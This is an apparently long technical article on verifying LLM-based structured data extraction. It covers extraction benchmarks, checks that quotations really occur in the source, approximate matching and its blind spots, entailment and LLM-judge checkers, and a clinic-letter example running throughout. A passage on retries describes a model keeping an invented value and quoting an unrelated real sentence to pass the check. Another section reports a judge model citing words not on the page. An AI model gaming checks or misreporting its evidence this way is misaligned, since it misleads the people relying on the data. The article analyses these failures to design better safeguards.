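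The tests are small and artificial, and the strongest models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. The inputs contain weak hints, such as thousands of likes or repeated calls from the same customer, so some "invented" labels are poor inferences rather than pure inventions. Even so, GPT-5.5's change from 0% to 100% is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

A null option is necessary but not sufficient, as the results from the open models show. Even without a form to fill in, these models invented reactions in most of their prose answers, so the form was not their main problem. Usman also ran five of them with constrained decoding and an option to decline. In 200 trials, none declined on any of the three fields that described the reaction. Developers should therefore test any model they choose on documents with known blanks.

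### Valid forms with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid structured output contains the right values. The main part of the benchmark has 5,000 records, each with a question, some Wikipedia text and a schema. In April 2026 they tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, ranked sixth overall.

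The median model followed the schema in 97.5% of these records. GLM-4.7 had the best accuracy for individual values, at 83.0%. GPT-5.4 followed the schema almost every time and got 82.5% of the values right, but only 48.6% of its records matched the answer key completely. The best accuracy was 67.2% on text taken from page images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one meeting, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

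Some of the 17% of values that the best model got wrong may have been faithful to the text. A value had to match the key exactly, so "United States" failed where the key had "USA", and a list in a different order failed even if every item was right. One of the published schemas includes a free-text explanation, which two correct answers would rarely word identically. Many questions require combining facts from two passages. An output that broke the schema scored zero for all its values. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the text records still contained errors after their review.

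The benchmark's "faithfulness" score is an F1 over the words shared by the model's answer and the answer key, so it doesn't check the answer against the source. If the key has "American" and the model writes "American film director", precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, which gives a score of 50%, even though the source may well support the longer answer.

The score can also miss serious errors because the software strips punctuation before comparing words. If it deletes the decimal point, "2.5 mg daily" becomes "25 mg daily", so a tenfold overdose scores 100%.

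In a small experiment on 115 meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for three models. This fits how masking works, since it removes invalid answers but does not remove wrong values of the right type.

### Large schemas

Length can make a model fail before accuracy becomes the issue. Contextual AI, a company that sells AI systems for working with documents, published *ExtractBench* in February 2026. (LlamaIndex has a separate benchmark of the same name.) It contains 35 PDFs, five schemas and 12,867 values extracted by hand. *ExtractBench* tested six models, all now superseded: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The main test included the schema in the prompt.

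| Documents | Fields in schema | Average length of correct output, tokens | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 | 90% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 | 67% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 | 39% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,222 | 62% |
| Financial reports | 369 | 24,418 | 0% |

No model produced a valid output for any financial report. Document length was not the main obstacle, since credit agreements averaged 137 pages and the only failures on them came from a 100-page limit on files sent to Claude. Research papers were harder despite their short schema because their reference lists made the output very long. But output length cannot fully explain the failures, because the financial reports needed about as many tokens as the research papers and did worse. The benchmark has only five schemas, so it cannot separate the effect of having many fields from other differences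 between the documents.

Across all documents, 4.6% of fields passed. Financial reports account for 84% of the fields, so this figure mostly reflects the failure on one schema. Without them, 28.0% passed, and within valid outputs the figure was 72.9%. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had a stray comma that a more tolerant program could remove.

Contextual AI repeated the test with the providers' structured modes, which use constrained decoding. Valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 out of 210 (51% to 37%). Most of the fall came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected as unsuitable for their grammars. This removed 26 outputs that had been valid.

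GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements, while GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers. These results do not contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because a structured mode can change the prompt as well as the decoding. Anthropic, for instance, adds instructions about the format. The results show that users cannot assume a provider's structured mode will accept a large schema or improve the answers.

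### Value, null and missing key

*ExtractBench* distinguishes three states of a field in the output. It can contain a value, it can contain null, or its key (the field's name) can be missing altogether. The clinic letter gives these combinations:

| Field | Answer key | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped drug | amlodipine | key missing | omission |
| Stopped drug | amlodipine | null | value lost, with a false statement that the letter has none |
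| Allergen | null | penicillin | invention |
| Allergen | null | null | correct blank |

If a scoring program treats null and a missing key as the same, its results don't show whether the model reported a blank or skipped the field. A structured mode can also remove this distinction from the output itself. OpenAI's structured mode requires every field to be present, according to a software warning quoted in the forum thread *Uses `.optional()` without `.nullable()` which is not supported by the API*. A model that overlooks a value must therefore still fill the field, so null can mean either a reported blank or an overlooked value. A status label such as "not stated" has the same problem, because a model can choose it without properly checking the source.

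### When only the prompt contains the schema

If a provider rejects a schema, the developer can put it in the prompt, check each output with a program and ask again when the check fails. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied 3,997 attempts of this kind by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Overall, 28.2% failed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. The other eight models together failed in 9.3% of attempts, and the three GPT-5.6 models had failure rates between 3.5% and 5.3%.

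In 681 failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in the marks that display text as code. This was the most common fault and was harmless in itself, but removing the marks made only 48.0% of these outputs valid. Nearly all the others also broke a length limit. The error message in the next request mentioned only the marks, so the model received no feedback on length until a later attempt. Verma suggests removing the marks first and then reporting any remaining errors, though the study did not test whether this reduces retries.

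Some of the schema's rules were too strict. Eighteen outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the length limits, typically because an answer had 417 to 500 characters when the limit was 400. All 18 passed when Verma checked them against higher limits. In another case, a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which failed because identifiers had to start with a letter.

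Format rules can damage faithful answers. A short length limit on quotations encourages the model to cut words that the value depends on, and a dose field that accepts only whole numbers excludes a dose of 2.5. If the program rejects null and retries, each new request demands a value again, and the run succeeds if the model invents one. Verma checked only whether outputs fitted the schema, so the study cannot show how often models invent values this way.

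### Right values in the wrong records

A form that covers many patients needs a structure that keeps each drug with the right patient. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this structuring step separately from reading. They gave six open models a shuffled list of records with every value already filled in and asked them to arrange the records into nested JSON.

With 48 records, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. It arranged one list out of 24 perfectly. Gemma 4 31B arranged 23 out of 24 perfectly, but only 12 when the hierarchy had more branching at its lowest level. When a misplaced value could be traced, the rest of its record had nearly always moved with it. In hospital data, for example, ramipril might keep its 2.5 mg dose but appear under the wrong patient. A check that only confirms that the drug and dose are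 in the source would miss this error.

Models either put records under the wrong heading or closed a group too early or too late, which put the next records at the wrong level. Sorting the input into the order of the output nearly eliminated wrong headings, and writing each record separately with its full path, such as "patient 12, drug 2", nearly eliminated wrong levels. With both changes, each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters correctly arranged all 48 new artificial lists and all 48 lists of protein data.

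The experiment does not show how many extraction errors arise in this way, because the models never had to find the values in a text. It still gives a reason to request a flat list, with one row per drug and the patient's identifier in each row, since a program can build the hierarchy from that list without error.

### Splitting a large form

The failure on the 369-field schema is a good reason to divide a large form into several requests. For a financial report, one request might cover the balance sheet and another cash flow, each with a schema small enough for the provider's structured mode. *ExtractBench* suggests this approach but does not test it, so a developer should compare the split requests with the single request on the same documents.

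When an extraction is split into several requests, linked values should stay in the same request. A drug, its dose and its start date belong together, because separate lists of drugs and doses would not show which dose goes with which drug. Each request also needs the parts of the document required to interpret its values, such as the visit date for a clinic letter or the note that says a table is in thousands of dollars.

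The clinic letter is short enough for one request in a structured mode. The schema should contain only the form, not facts about the patient, because Anthropic stores schemas for up to 24 hours without the protection it gives to patient data in messages. A list of permitted patient names should therefore go in the message, and a program can check the returned name against it.

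## Checking that the quoted words are in the document

A quotation beside each value helps only if its words are really in the document. A program can check this by searching the text, and McCammon recommends leaving language models out of the job when a quotation is verbatim, because an ordinary search is cheaper and faster. The check has six steps:

1. Keep the exact text that the model received.
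2. Normalise spaces and characters in the text and the quotation.
3. Search for an exact match.
4. If there is none, look for the closest approximate match.
5. Record where the match begins and ends.
6. If both searches fail, ask the model again or mark the answer as failed.

### Keep the text that the model received

Two programs seldom turn a PDF into exactly the same text, so a search can fail even when the model quoted correctly. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared quotations that Gemini 2.5 Pro took from PDFs of climate papers with text that a separate program, olmOCR 2, had produced from the same files. At a threshold of 80% similarity, 7.7% of the quotations had no match. Leaving out quotations that described tables and figures lowered the rate to 1.4%. The paper labelled every mismatch a hallucination,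 but attributed a large share of them to differences in how the two programs read tables and figures.

olmOCR can also correct misspelt words, as Lee and colleagues found. If it corrected "Feburary", a model that quoted the misspelling faithfully would fail the check.

The simplest safeguard is to convert the PDF to text, send that text to the model and store it with the answers. This discards the page layout, which matters for tables. A developer who uploads the PDF instead should expect some false alarms.

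### Normalise, then search

The program makes the same changes to the stored text and to the quotation. It also records where each character came from, so it can report positions in the original.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a typical set of matching rules. Their program ignored capitalization and the differences between curly and straight quotation marks and between kinds of dash. It reduced any run of spaces to one and removed reference numbers, bullets and table markup. A quotation with an ellipsis passed if its fragments occurred in the text in the right order, not counting fragments shorter than ten characters.

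The study tested 14 models on 222 artificial questions about clinical guidelines. The models had to support each claim with a quotation from the guideline sections they received. The table gives the percentage of quotations that passed at each stage for five of the models.

| Model | Exact | Only after normalising | Only with an ellipsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 |
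| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The best models of September 2026 copied short passages almost perfectly, but the conditions were favourable because the text was clean and the quotations from Claude Opus 5 averaged 176 characters. The check matters more for small, cheap models, which developers often choose for large collections. Almost a quarter of all quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the document only after normalisation.

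Each rule can also hide a real difference. Removing all punctuation turns 2.5 into 25. Ignoring capitals makes mW (milliwatt) match MW (megawatt), a unit a billion times larger. Unicode's compatibility form, a common way of standardising characters, turns 10⁵ into 105. A program should therefore preserve decimal points, signs, superscripts and the capitalisation of units.

Ellipses are even riskier. The quotation "started on ramipril … was stopped because of ankle swelling" would pass the check because both fragments are in the clinic letter in that order, but the letter says the doctor stopped amlodipine because of the swelling. A schema that accepts a list of separate quotations removes the need for ellipses.

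The search also needs to match only whole words and numbers, so that "5 mg daily" does not match the end of "2.5 mg daily".

### When a quotation occurs several times

The program should look for every match instead of stopping at the first. If there is only one, it records the start and end positions. If there are several, it uses the occurrence number supplied by the model. If that number is missing or higher than the number of matches, the program should prompt the model for a longer quotation. If the longer quotation also has several matches, the program can store all the positions and mark the answer for a person to check.

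Some systems automatically choose which matching passage to use. The matching program in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) takes the closest match and, in a tie, the one that appears first. If a medication list had "5 mg once daily" after two drugs, that rule would always link the quotation to the first drug.

### SafePassage and approximate alignment

An exact search rejects a quotation if the model has corrected even one letter. In *SafePassage*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) of the company Pattern Data describe a pipeline that tolerates such changes. They tested it on Canadian refugee decisions, using nine language models, all now superseded, to extract dates, places, organisations, judges and types of hearing.

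In SafePassage, the language model first returns each value with a "context", a short passage that it copies from the document as evidence. The program then aligns the context with the document and rejects the answer if the match is too poor. Finally, a second model judges whether the matched passage supports the value.

The alignment step uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists have used since 1981 to find similar stretches in two molecules. It compares the quotation with the document character by character and fills in a grid. The cell H(i, j) holds the best score for an alignment that ends at character i of the quotation and character j of the document. It is the largest of four numbers:

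> 0
> H(i − 1, j − 1) + points for a match, or − a penalty for a mismatch
> H(i − 1, j) − a penalty for skipping a character of the quotation
> H(i, j − 1) − a penalty for skipping a character of the document

The zero lets an alignment begin anywhere, so a short quotation can match a passage in the middle of a long document. The method is called local alignment because it searches for the best matching stretch, whereas a global alignment must match the two texts from end to end.

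Suppose a match earns 2 points, and a mismatch or a skipped character costs 1. Aligning "25" from a quotation with "2.5" in the document gives this grid:

| | 2 | . | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The highest score is 3. Tracing back from that cell shows that the program matched "2" with "2", skipped the decimal point and matched "5" with "5". The two matches add 4 points and the skipped character subtracts 1.

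SafePassage then calculates a simpler score from the best alignment:

> alignment score = M / L

M is the number of matching characters and L is the length of the alignment, including mismatches and skipped characters. In one of the paper's examples, 31 characters match over a length of 35, which gives a score of 0.886. SafePassage keeps an answer if its score is at least 0.6.

The threshold is low because the models often changed what they copied. o4-mini changed the fewest entities, about 5% of those it extracted, and Llama 4 Scout changed the most, 42%. Many of the changes corrected scanning errors, as when a model wrote "October 2007" for "o ctober 2007". Models also corrected spelling and capitals, added or dropped words, and sometimes translated between English and French, as when one wrote "chambres" where the document had "chamb ers".

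Leaving words out of a quotation can be a serious error. In one decision, two dates followed the French words for "date of hearing", 2 February 2012 and 24 July 2012. The model's quotation kept only the second. All 35 of its characters match, but the skipped date extends the alignment to 52 characters, so the score is 35/52, or 0.67. The quotation passes, even though a reader can't tell from it that the document gives two dates.

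The formula has another gap, because L is the length of the aligned stretch, not the whole quotation. Suppose a model quotes "ramipril 2.5 mg daily for heart failure", but the last three words aren't in the document. If the penalties are high enough to end the alignment after "daily", the score is 21/21, or 1. Dividing by the length of the quotation instead gives 21/39, or 0.54, which fails. A program should therefore check both ratios.

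### A wrong dose that scores 0.95

The main weakness of approximate matching is that it weights all characters equally. The table shows the scores for some small differences, calculated with the points above and ignoring capitals.

| Quotation | Document | M / L | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | o ctober 2007 | 12/13 = 0.92 | none |
| on 17 February | on 17 Feburary | 13/15 = 0.87 | none |
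| ramipril 25 mg daily | ramipril 2.5 mg daily | 20/21 = 0.95 | ten times the dose |
| patient is taking ramipril | patient is not taking ramipril | 26/30 = 0.87 | opposite meaning |
| hydralazine | hydroxyzine | 8/11 = 0.73 | a different drug |

All five pass at a threshold of 0.6. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the tenfold overdose scores higher than either harmless correction, so any threshold that rejects the overdose also rejects "February". Longer quotations make the error even harder to detect. If the model quotes the whole sentence about ramipril with the wrong dose, the score is 66/67, or 0.985.

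Counting words instead of characters helps only with short quotations. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* allows changes to up to 15% of a quotation's tokens. If each word or number counts as one token, "ramipril 25 mg daily" has four, too few to allow any change, so the wrong dose is rejected. The full sentence has 13 tokens, so one can differ and the check would accept the wrong dose.

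A comparison that ignores word order is weaker still. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a citation-checking system that first tries an exact match, then checks whether one sentence contains the other, and finally compares the sets of words in the two sentences. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences fail all three tests. That figure is hard to interpret because the last test is so lenient. For example, it can't distinguish "aspirin after heparin" from "heparin after aspirin", since both contain the same words.

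Sometimes this tolerance is deliberate. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses approximate matching so that a sentence with "1953" still matches a source with "1954". It aims to find which part of the input influenced a sentence, and a wrong year does not change that. In extraction, however, the year may be the value someone needs.

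### Compare the important parts exactly

The scores in the table suggest a remedy. The program can use approximate matching to find the passage, and then require an exact match for the parts in which a small change alters the meaning:

- **Numbers**, including decimal points, signs and ranges.
- **Units**, such as mg and micrograms.
- **Names** of people, drugs, organisations and months.
- **Negations**, such as "no", "not", "without" and "denies".

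The program lists these items in order for the quotation and for the matched passage, and rejects the quotation if the lists differ. Other words may vary. The overdose example fails because one list contains 25 and the other 2.5. "Patient is taking ramipril" fails because its list lacks the word "not", and the refugee decision example fails because the passage contains a date that the quotation omits. "October 2007" passes once the program removes the stray space in "o ctober", and "17 February" passes if the program treats "Feburary" as a spelling of the month.

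This rule will also reject some good quotations. If a scanner turned "10 mg" into "l0 mg", with a letter l for the digit 1, a model's quotation of "10 mg" will fail the check. Sending that case to a person is reasonable, since the stored text is doubtful at that point.

A language model can also judge near matches. McCammon used an approximate search to cut a long transcript down to a short extract, then had a model find the quotation there. This raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points compared with giving the model the whole transcript, and cut the average cost per correct answer from 5.5 cents to 0.45 cents. But the task was to locate passages, and a model that locates the right passage may still overlook a changed digit, so the exact comparison should come afterwards.

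### Citations in court judgments

Legal citations show how to compare the parts of a value when its wording varies. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract the legal issues and citations from about 330,000 Italian tax-court judgments. A program then tested each citation of a law, ruling or official practice in up to three ways:

1. It searched the judgment for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
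2. It converted the citation to a standard identifier and looked for the same identifier among the citations in the judgment. This matches an abbreviated reference with a full one.
3. It searched for the citation's number and then for its year within 100 characters of the number.

Passing any one test was enough. General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number, so they had to both appear in the judgment and be on a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts had drawn up.

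The experts checked 264 citations extracted from 50 judgments. Of these, 31 (11.7%) were unsupported. The filter removed 29 of the unsupported citations and 7 of the 233 valid ones. Of the 228 citations that remained, 2 (0.9%) were unsupported.

Twenty of the 31 unsupported citations were presented as legal principles. Twelve of those 20 were phrases that appeared in the judgment but were not principles, so a text search alone would have passed them. Only 11 of the 235 citations of other kinds (4.7%) were unsupported, so the large overall improvement depends heavily on the experts' list.

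The two that passed were court rulings whose number and year appeared in the judgment but whose court was wrong. The third test does not compare courts. Adding that comparison would apply the same principle as comparing drug names and units, although court names vary more in form.

### Failed checks and retries

When a quotation fails the check, the program can send the error back to the model and ask for another answer. Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues did this in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (November 2026), a study of 24,588 abstracts about patients with sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. The model, gpt-oss-120b, received one abstract and one of 53 fields at a time. Every value needed a quotation that matched text in the abstract, apart from differences in capitals and spaces. The model had three attempts and received the error message after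 each failure.

If the third attempt failed, the program left the field out of the record and logged the error. It stored "unknown", or an empty list, only when the model reported that the abstract did not give the information. A failed check does not show whether the document contains the value, so recording a failure as null would add a false statement to the data.

Some systems give a negative answer when a quotation fails the check. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether research papers are original, changes "can refute" to "cannot refute" when it cannot verify the supporting quotation. This is a cautious default when the claim is that a paper is unoriginal. In a medical form, the same approach could leave an allergy unrecorded because the model misquoted the text that mentions it.

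In the sarcoma study, only 0.5% of the roughly 1.3 million abstract-field pairs failed all three attempts. But each abstract had 53 fields, so these failures affected 20.8% of the abstracts. The most common cause, in 60.9% of the failures, was a quotation that did not occur in the abstract.

Medical reviewers then checked the answers for 100 abstracts. They disagreed with the program in 57 of the 1,116 cases where either gave a value. The program had missed a value in one of these cases and given a wrong or unnecessary value in the other 56, even though each of those 56 values came with a quotation that was in the abstract. Reichenpfader and colleagues explain that a quotation may concern another tumour, or a period measured from the wrong starting point.

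Retrying after a failed check can make a model more likely to quote words that are in the document but don't support the extracted value. The error message shows the model which test it failed, and the easiest way to pass is to quote any words from the text. Suppose a model enters "no known allergies" for Ms Okafor and invents a sentence to support it. After the error message, it could keep the value and quote "Blood pressure today 148/92", which passes because it is in the document, although it has nothing to do with allergies.

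Retrying after a failed check gives an invented value more chances to pass. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of pairing the value with a real but irrelevant quotation, 10% of invented values pass with one attempt and 27% (1 − 0.9³) pass within three. Retrying does not change the model, but fine-tuning it on the accepted answers could train it to keep pairing invented values with irrelevant quotations.

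A better error message would instruct the model to reconsider both the value and the quotation, and repeat that null is allowed. The program should also store each attempt. If the model keeps the same value but quotes an unrelated passage on a later attempt, the answer needs a closer check.

### Scanned pages

The stored text of a scanned letter comes from a text-recognition program, which may have misread the page. If the page has "2.5 mg" and the program reads "25 mg", a model can copy "25 mg" from the stored text. The quotation then matches that text, and every comparison of numbers and units succeeds, but the dose is wrong.

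Recognition programs also break up words and change the reading order (Anvari, 2026, *From Pixels to Pairs*). If a program reads across two columns, it may put a drug from one beside a dose from the other, and a model can then quote a phrase that is not on the page. Anvari gave five small open models clean text and the output of three recognition programs. The model that did best on clean text was no longer the best in 10 of 27 comparisons with recognised text, so tests on clean documents may not identify the best model for scans.

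The recognition program should save the position of each word on the page along with the text. When a quotation matches, the software can show a reviewer where it appears in the original image. For important numbers, a second reading of the image can catch mistakes.

Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, took this approach with handwritten memory and reasoning tests. GPT-5.4-mini did far better when it read the images directly than when it received text from Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition program. To check the results, GPT-4.1-mini read the same pages independently. The system accepted a page if the two models agreed on its type and every score, and sent the rest to a person. This reduced manual work by 63.8% and raised accuracy from 88% to 97.5%. Agreement between the models is limited evidence that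 a reading is correct, because both come from OpenAI and could misread a faint digit in the same way.

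## Checking that the quoted passage supports the answer

Suppose a model enters amlodipine as Ms Okafor's current drug and quotes "Her amlodipine was stopped" as evidence. A text search finds the quotation in the letter, so the answer passes any check that only compares wording, even though the quotation means she was taken off the drug. Wrong values in the sarcoma study passed the text search in the same way. Catching these errors requires checking whether the passage's meaning supports the answer.

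### Turning an answer into a sentence to test

An extracted value such as "amlodipine" is true or false only when it is attached to a field. In SafePassage, Barrow and colleagues joined the field name to its value, as in "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and compared the result with the passage that the alignment step found, "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012". A full sentence based on the field's description is more exact, such as "The patient takes amlodipine after this visit" for the current drug. The sentence for a dose should also name the drug, because a passage about a different drug could support "Dose: 2.5 mg daily".

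An entailment model takes the passage and the sentence and estimates three probabilities: that the passage implies the sentence, that it contradicts the sentence, and that it does neither (neutral). The probabilities below are invented.

| Passage | Sentence to test | Implies | Neutral | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Okafor, 61, was started on ramipril 2.5 mg daily | The patient takes ramipril after this visit | 94% | 5% | 1% |
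| Her amlodipine was stopped because of ankle swelling | The patient takes amlodipine after this visit | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Blood pressure today 148/92 | The patient has no known allergies | 1% | 97% | 2% |

The program accepts a value if the probability in the "Implies" column is above a set threshold. The other two columns help explain a rejection. A contradiction suggests the value is in the wrong field, while a neutral result suggests an irrelevant quotation or an invented value.

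A language model can also judge whether a passage supports a value by following written instructions. Barrow and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason about each value before deciding. One example in their prompt pairs the value "Judge: Joe Burrow" with the passage "the claimant joe burrow". The model should reject this value because the passage gives him a different role. A language model can check a new field as soon as someone describes it, but each check costs more than with a small entailment model. Neither method can check a null, because a null has no passage to test.

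### How much text the checker needs

A quotation can be too short to judge. If the model quotes only "Her amlodipine", it leaves out the words that show the answer is wrong. The program should therefore extend every quotation to full sentences before the check. It should also combine all the quotations for a value, such as the two quoted for Ms Okafor's start date.

Even a full sentence may depend on earlier text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, give the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which a checker can't use as evidence without knowing who "he" is and which company "its" refers to. Their system checks claims in book summaries and in answers about news. A language model first selects the relevant sentences. If these come from the source documents, the model then receives the full passages around them to judge the claim.

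Metropolitansky and Larson tested GPT-4o on 415 claims, varying the number of sentences it searched at a time from 20 to 320. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. On books, it stayed between 78% and 82%. On news, it was highest with 40 sentences (85.6%) but lower with 80 (76.0%) than with 320 (81.7%), so the results are too irregular to establish a best length.

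GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly when given a whole book with each claim, rejecting only 17.7% and 31.2% of the unsupported claims, respectively. VeriTrail rejected 86.5% in its strictest setting, but more than half of the claims it rejected were in fact supported. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro are long superseded, and current models may do better with a whole book.

Support scores also depend on how much text is given as evidence. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, used GPT-5.4 to extract specifications from 20 hardware datasheets. Their system kept the section of the datasheet that each value came from, and a language-model judge found that this section supported 98.8% of the values. When GPT-5.4 instead processed each datasheet in one request and quoted its own evidence, the figure was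 76.1%. Part of this gap arises because a section can include a whole table with its headings and units, which makes it more likely to support a value than a short quotation is. Any quotation that an exact text search did not find also counted against the model, even if the datasheet supported the value elsewhere.

For a letter as short as Ms Okafor's, the checker can receive the whole letter with the quotation marked. It should report separately whether the marked passage supports the value and whether anything else in the letter does. If the support comes only from elsewhere in the letter, the value can stay but needs a new quotation.

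### SafePassage's evidence scorer

Barrow and colleagues compared several checkers on the nine models' answers from the refugee decisions, 1,500 of which they annotated by hand. In one unsupported case, a model gave "Private" as the type of hearing but quoted only "date(s) of hearing". In another, it gave Canada as a place based on the phrase "refugee protection division".

The checkers had to flag unsupported values, so precision is the share of flagged values that were unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported values that the checker flagged.

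| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, a small entailment model, untuned | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on machine labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on machine labels, then human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

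The small model was trained on about 40,000 verdicts from the GPT-4.1 judge and 500 human labels, which took about two hours to produce. After training on both, it outperformed the judge. By the paper's estimates, a million checks would cost less than a dollar with the small model and about $2,000 with GPT-4.1.

However, the test was small. The precision and recall of all four DeBERTaV3 versions match whole-number counts if the test contained 105 unsupported values, in which case the best version caught 90 and GPT-4.1 about 82. The training and test values also came from the same collection and the same seven fields, so a hospital would need to label its own examples and could not expect the same scores.

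According to its abstract, SafePassage reduces hallucinations by up to 85%. This figure is the best checker's recall on unsupported values (0.857), not the accuracy of the answers it accepts. If a hospital extracted 10,000 values, 500 of them unsupported, the checker would catch about 428 and leave about 72 in the database. The recall estimate is based on only 105 cases, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 91%, which would leave between 44 and 111 unsupported values.

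### Why precision changes with the error rate

Precision depends on how common unsupported values are, as well as on the checker:

> precision = r × u / [r × u + f × (1 − u)]

Here r is recall, u is the share of values that are unsupported, and f is the share of supported values that the checker wrongly flags. If the SafePassage test had 1,000 values, the published figures imply that the best checker wrongly flagged 7 of 895 supported values, so f is about 0.8%. The table applies the same r and f to three collections of 10,000 values.

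| Unsupported values | Caught | Missed | Supported values flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 (10.5%, as in the test) | 900 | 150 | 70 | 93% |
| 500 (5%) | 428 | 72 | 74 | 85% |
| 100 (1%) | 86 | 14 | 77 | 53% |

With a more accurate extractor, almost half of the flags would be false alarms, although the checker would be no worse. Deleting every flagged value would also turn more than 70 supported values into omissions. The checker's recall can change too, because a better extractor's errors may be harder to recognise.

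### How language-model judges fail

Models used as judges are good at rejecting a passage on the wrong subject but much worse at rejecting one on the right subject that does not support the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the point. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had substituted a different case or changed only the page number.

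The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page from the right case is like a wrong sentence from the right letter, because both share names and subject matter with the correct passage.

In one example, the paragraph quoted a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page supplied was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation quoted a sentence about context that was not on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, its explanation falsely claimed that the page expressly or explicitly stated something. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence for its verdict, and any words it quotes need to be searched for in the page's text, as the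 extractor's quotations are.

Verma then told the models to check that quoted words were on the page and not to accept a passage just because it was on the same topic. The table gives the results for court opinions, in percent.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
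| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical but not more selective. This is a fair description of GPT-4o, which flagged almost half of the valid citations. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because the prompt raised that model's detection of wrong pages by 15 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by only one.

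A text search could have prevented many of these mistakes. When the paragraph contained a verbatim quotation and GPT-5 failed to notice that the page was wrong, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run the search first and give the judge only the quotations it finds.

The percentages themselves probably don't apply to form filling, because legal arguments are longer and subtler than a dose or a date, and newer models have replaced all those tested. Some of the altered citations may have been valid by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

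Judges can also require too little or too much evidence for a value. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined mistakes by leading models that checked other systems' work against lists of requirements. Some accepted partial evidence as complete, and others added requirements that were not on the list. A lenient judge might accept 17 February 2025 as Ms Okafor's start date because the day and month match, while a strict one might reject 2026 because the letter never states the year. The judge's instructions should therefore specify which inferences and changes of format are allowed.

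A developer can test a judge by planting known errors in correct forms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason, so the test should also check the judge's reasons.

### When a second model improves the answers

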